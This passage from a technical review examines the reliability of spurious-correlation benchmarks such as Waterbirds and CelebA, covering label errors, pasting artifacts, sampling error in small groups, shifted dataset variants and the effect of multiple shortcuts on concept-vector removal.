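$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{labels}\mid\text{images},\ \text{reweighted network})}{P(\text{labels}\mid\text{images},\ \text{standard network})}$$

A high $K$, which here is unrelated to the number of concepts, means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. For each benchmark, they plot its agreement with every other benchmark against the difference in $K$. If agreement falls as the difference grows, the benchmark gets a high convergent validity score.

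| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
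| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

Waterbirds and CelebA pass all three tests. ImageNetBG, a dataset for studying image backgrounds, fails all three, and MultiNLI fails the last. The line between passing and failing is a matter of judgement, since MetaShift passes the second test with a spread of 2.95 while ImageNetBG fails it with 2.16.

Bell and colleagues made Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes in place of water and land. Including it among the benchmarks probably raises Waterbirds' convergent validity, because a near-copy with the same $K$ should agree with it. Yet LISA, which trains on mixtures of images, came first on Waterbirds with 87.0%, while reweighting came first on Citybirds with 90.5%. Someone who chose LISA for its Waterbirds result would have got 88.5% on Citybirds, less than the 89.5% of group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks.

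The audit ranks training methods, and nobody appears to have repeated it for concept vectors. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that concept vectors ranked by removal results on Waterbirds would keep the same order on CelebA, where the correlated feature is harder to locate and the correlation has a different structure.

Bell and colleagues also object to CelebA on ethical grounds, although it passes their tests. Its gender label is binary and comes from an outside annotator, and they argue that using it reinforces views that can harm people who don't fit the categories. They think researchers should not use CelebA for benchmarking.

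### Land birds labelled as waterbirds

Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) reported two errors in Waterbirds in *MaskTune*. Some land birds had the label "waterbird" because of similar species names, and some background photographs already contained birds. They corrected the labels, manually removed the images with extra birds, and published the corrected dataset. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) confirms that the mislabelled species are the meadowlark, wood-pewee and towhee already noted among the seabirds.

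CUB has about 59 photographs of each species, so these three species make up roughly 7% of the waterbird class. If their photographs are spread evenly over the splits, about 43 of the 642 test images labelled "waterbirds on land" actually show land birds. A classifier that identified every bird correctly would disagree with the labels on those 43 images, and its worst-group accuracy would be about 93%.

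The errors also make a network more likely to learn the shortcut. By the same estimate, the training set has about 70 of these land birds on water labelled "waterbird", alongside 184 correctly labelled landbirds on water. For a towhee on a lake, the lake predicts the given label better than the bird's appearance does. A network could instead memorise that towhees are labelled "waterbird", but it has few examples to learn this from.

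Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report 80.8% worst-group accuracy with standard training on their corrected version, compared with the 60% Sagawa and colleagues reported on the original. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the corrections because the two figures come from different training runs. Rudner and colleagues later reported 74.9% with standard training. Jo and colleagues provide a closer comparison for group DRO, whose worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1% when they corrected the labels.

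When a model relies less on the shortcut, a removal method also has less room to improve it. On the corrected version, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues measured 89.3% for group DRO, only 8.5 points above standard training. A removal method that gained 8 points there would have closed almost the whole gap, whereas the same gain on the original dataset could be modest.

The birds in the background photographs cause a different problem for concept vectors. If ocean scenes sometimes contain gulls, a "water background" vector can also encode gulls, even when the researcher uses equal numbers of images from all four groups. The group labels would not reveal this because they don't record birds in the background. Comparing the same pasted bird on a lake and in a forest would not reveal it either, unless the researcher first removed scenes that contain birds.

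### Traces of cutting and pasting

A cut-out bird can keep a thin rim of its original surroundings if the mask isn't exact. Because waterbirds were often photographed near water, a gull pasted into a forest may still have a little sea around its edge. If the outline were 300 pixels long in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a rim one pixel wide would cover only 0.6% of the image. But the rim stays with the bird on any background, so balancing the groups doesn't remove it. A "water background" vector that responded to the rim would seem to respond to waterbirds.

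Other traces of the pasting are less likely to bias a vector. Pasted birds can have sharp edges, no shadow or reflection, and lighting that doesn't match the scene. Both classes went through the same process, so these features are weak predictors of the label and mostly cancel unless the comparison images are ordinary photographs.

In one check of their measure, Bell and colleagues covered the birds with random coloured noise. $K$ increased, as it should when the birds become harder to recognise, but they note that the outline remained visible even under heavy noise. Testing a background vector without any information about the bird would require hiding its shape too, for example behind a rectangle of the same size in every image.

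### How reliable are the CelebA labels?

Errors in CelebA are harder to correct, because many of its attributes have no clear boundary. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), two people independently labelled all 40 attributes in 1,000 images. They disagreed least about eyeglasses, in only 3 images. For some attributes, they disagreed in at least 150.

Even when two people agree on an attribute, the published labels may not match their judgement. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) reports that "no beard" and "mouth slightly open" had high agreement in that study but large errors in CelebA's own labels. *MAAD-Face* (2020) checked CelebA's labels against new manual annotations and found them 85% accurate over all attributes. *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images* (2018) reports that the labels also vary between photographs of the same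 person. Some of this variation is legitimate, since people dye their hair and smiling lifts the cheeks, but the shape of a nose should stay the same.

The gender label seems to be among the more consistent ones. An image classifier in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* matched it in 98.4% of validation images, which shows that the label can be predicted from the photograph but not that it matches how the person identifies.

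Even a low rate of label errors would seriously affect the rare group of blond men. If 1% of hair labels were wrong at random, about 76 non-blond men in the test set would be labelled "blond", and they would make up 42% of the 180 "blond men". An accurate classifier could then get only about 58% of the group right. Group DRO reached 88.9% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, so random errors must be much rarer than this. Systematic errors could still be common. If annotators tended to label light brown hair as blond, a network could learn to do the same and be marked correct.

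### Sampling error in the smallest groups

Worst-group accuracy often depends on a small number of test images. If a classifier's true accuracy on a group of $n$ images is $p$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Test images | Number | Standard error at 90% accuracy | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men, CelebA | 180 | 2.2 points | 85.6–94.4% |
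| Blond women, CelebA | 2,480 | 0.6 points | 88.8–91.2% |
| Waterbirds on land | 642 | 1.2 points | 87.7–92.3% |
| All Waterbirds test images | 5,794 | 0.4 points | 89.2–90.8% |

Averaging over several training runs doesn't remove this error, because every run uses the same test images. If the 180 photographs of blond men happen to include many difficult ones, all the runs will score too low. The variation between runs, which papers often report after a ± sign, adds to this error.

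Two methods can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same images, because only the images on which they disagree matter. Suppose they disagree on 18 of the 180 blond men. If they were equally good, each would be right on about nine. To reach the usual 5% significance level, one method would have to be right on at least 14 and the other on at most four, a difference of at least 5.6 percentage points in worst-group accuracy. Papers rarely report how often two methods disagree, so readers usually can't do this calculation.

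Bell and colleagues found that LISA, reweighting, resampling and group DRO all scored between 84.8% and 87.0% on Waterbirds. That range corresponds to 14 of the 642 waterbirds on land, so the order of the four methods could well change with a new set of test birds.

Taking the minimum over groups biases the measured accuracy slightly downward. If a classifier has a true accuracy of 90% on two groups of 642 images each, the lower of the two measured accuracies averages about 89.3%. A method that makes the groups more equal therefore looks slightly worse than it is.

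A researcher could reduce the sampling error on Waterbirds by pasting each test bird onto several land scenes, but the gain is limited because the number of different birds stays the same. CelebA has another 1,387 blond men in its training set and 182 in its validation set, and a researcher could move some of them to the test set before training the network.

### Different datasets with the same name

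Two papers that report results on "Waterbirds" may have used different images. Even "corrected Waterbirds" has two meanings. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the scenes with extra birds, while Jo and colleagues describe correcting only the labels.

| Version | What differs from the released dataset |
|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 50–95% (Holstege and colleagues) | Strength of the correlation |
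| Corrected Waterbirds | Three species have new labels; one version also leaves out scenes with extra birds |
| Shifted Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land are all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test |
| CelebA, 50–95% (Holstege and colleagues) | Half the people are blond; strength of the correlation varies |
| CelebA with glasses (Holstege and colleagues) | Blond hair is correlated with gender and with not wearing glasses |
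| Shifted CelebA | Blond men have no glasses in training and all wear glasses in the test |

Jo and colleagues made the two shifted versions to test what happens when a minority group looks different in training and testing. Their method extends group DRO to account for changes within each group. During training, it moves each image's activations a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss, and allows longer moves for smaller groups. PDE, one of the methods they compared it with, starts from a balanced training set and expands it in stages. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

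| Method | Waterbirds | Shifted Waterbirds | CelebA | Shifted CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 91.7 | 89.3 | 59.8 |
| LISA | 89.2 | 79.1 | 89.3 | 60.6 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 90.2 | 89.2 | 80.7 | 50.3 |
| PDE | 90.3 | 84.4 | 91.0 | 56.3 |
| Jo and colleagues | 90.8 | 93.7 | 90.4 | 72.1 |

The five methods are within 1.6 points of each other on the released Waterbirds, but up to 14.6 points apart on the shifted version. PDE is the best on the released CelebA and the second worst on the shifted one. The shifted CelebA figures are probably imprecise, because few blond men in the dataset wear glasses. With 30 test images, for example, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of 8 points.

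Group DRO seems to do better on Shifted Waterbirds than on the unshifted version, although the shifted task should be harder. Jo and colleagues attribute this apparent gain to the label errors, because a minority test group of only seabirds excludes the three mislabelled species. With corrected labels, group DRO did better on the unshifted version (94.1%) than on the shifted one (91.7%), as expected.

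A shift of this kind would also affect concept vectors, even those learned from equal groups. Suppose 80% of the waterbirds on water are seabirds, while all the waterbirds on land are waterfowl. Subtracting land from water within the waterbird class then leaves a difference between seabirds and waterfowl, and averaging with the landbirds halves it. If $s$ and $d$ are perpendicular directions for seabirds and waterfowl, the background vector becomes

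$$v=w+0.4\,s-0.4\,d$$

The vector's cosine with the true background direction $w$ is 0.87. The four groups are the same size and their labels are correct, but the vector still contains information about the bird.

### More than one shortcut

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, so a network that stops using the background has little left to use except the bird. Real images often contain several possible shortcuts. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* found that a CLIP model's accuracy on the ImageNet class "baby pacifier" differed by 62.1% depending on whether a baby was present, and its accuracy on "eraser" by 18.5% depending on whether a hand was present. These cues are objects rather than backgrounds, and one image can contain several of them.

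The UrbanCars dataset contains two shortcuts by design. The label is the type of car, urban or country, and it is correlated with both the background and a second object near the car. A network can therefore stop using one shortcut and rely more on the other.

The additive model shows how this would affect a removal experiment. Assume each shortcut matches the label in 95% of the training images, the two shortcuts are independent within each class, all signals are equally strong, and the noise variance is 0.1. The next table gives the accuracy of a least-squares classifier before and after perfectly deleting the background direction.

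| Which shortcut points to the wrong answer | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 88% | 98% |
| Second object only | 88% | 70% |
| Both | 40% | 70% |

Deleting the background raises worst-group accuracy, the usual measure of success, from 40% to 70%. But on images where only the second object is misleading, accuracy falls by 18 points, because the background no longer offsets the object. The background vector is perfect in this example, so the loss comes entirely from the remaining shortcut. A researcher whose dataset has labels only for the background would see the improvement but not the loss.

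A second shortcut also makes the test of alignment stricter. A vector for the background should respond to the background but not to the car or the second object, whereas on Waterbirds it can only be confused with the bird. The mean-difference vector for the background contains 0.90 of the car direction and 0.81 of the second object's direction. Its cosine with the true background direction is 0.64, whereas it would be 0.74 with a single shortcut of the same strength.

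Adding a second shortcut makes the smallest groups even smaller. Two yes/no shortcuts and two classes make eight groups, and in this example both shortcuts are misleading in only 0.25% of the training images. A training set of 8,000 images would have 20 such images, 10 per class, while the Waterbirds training set has 56 images of waterbirds on land.
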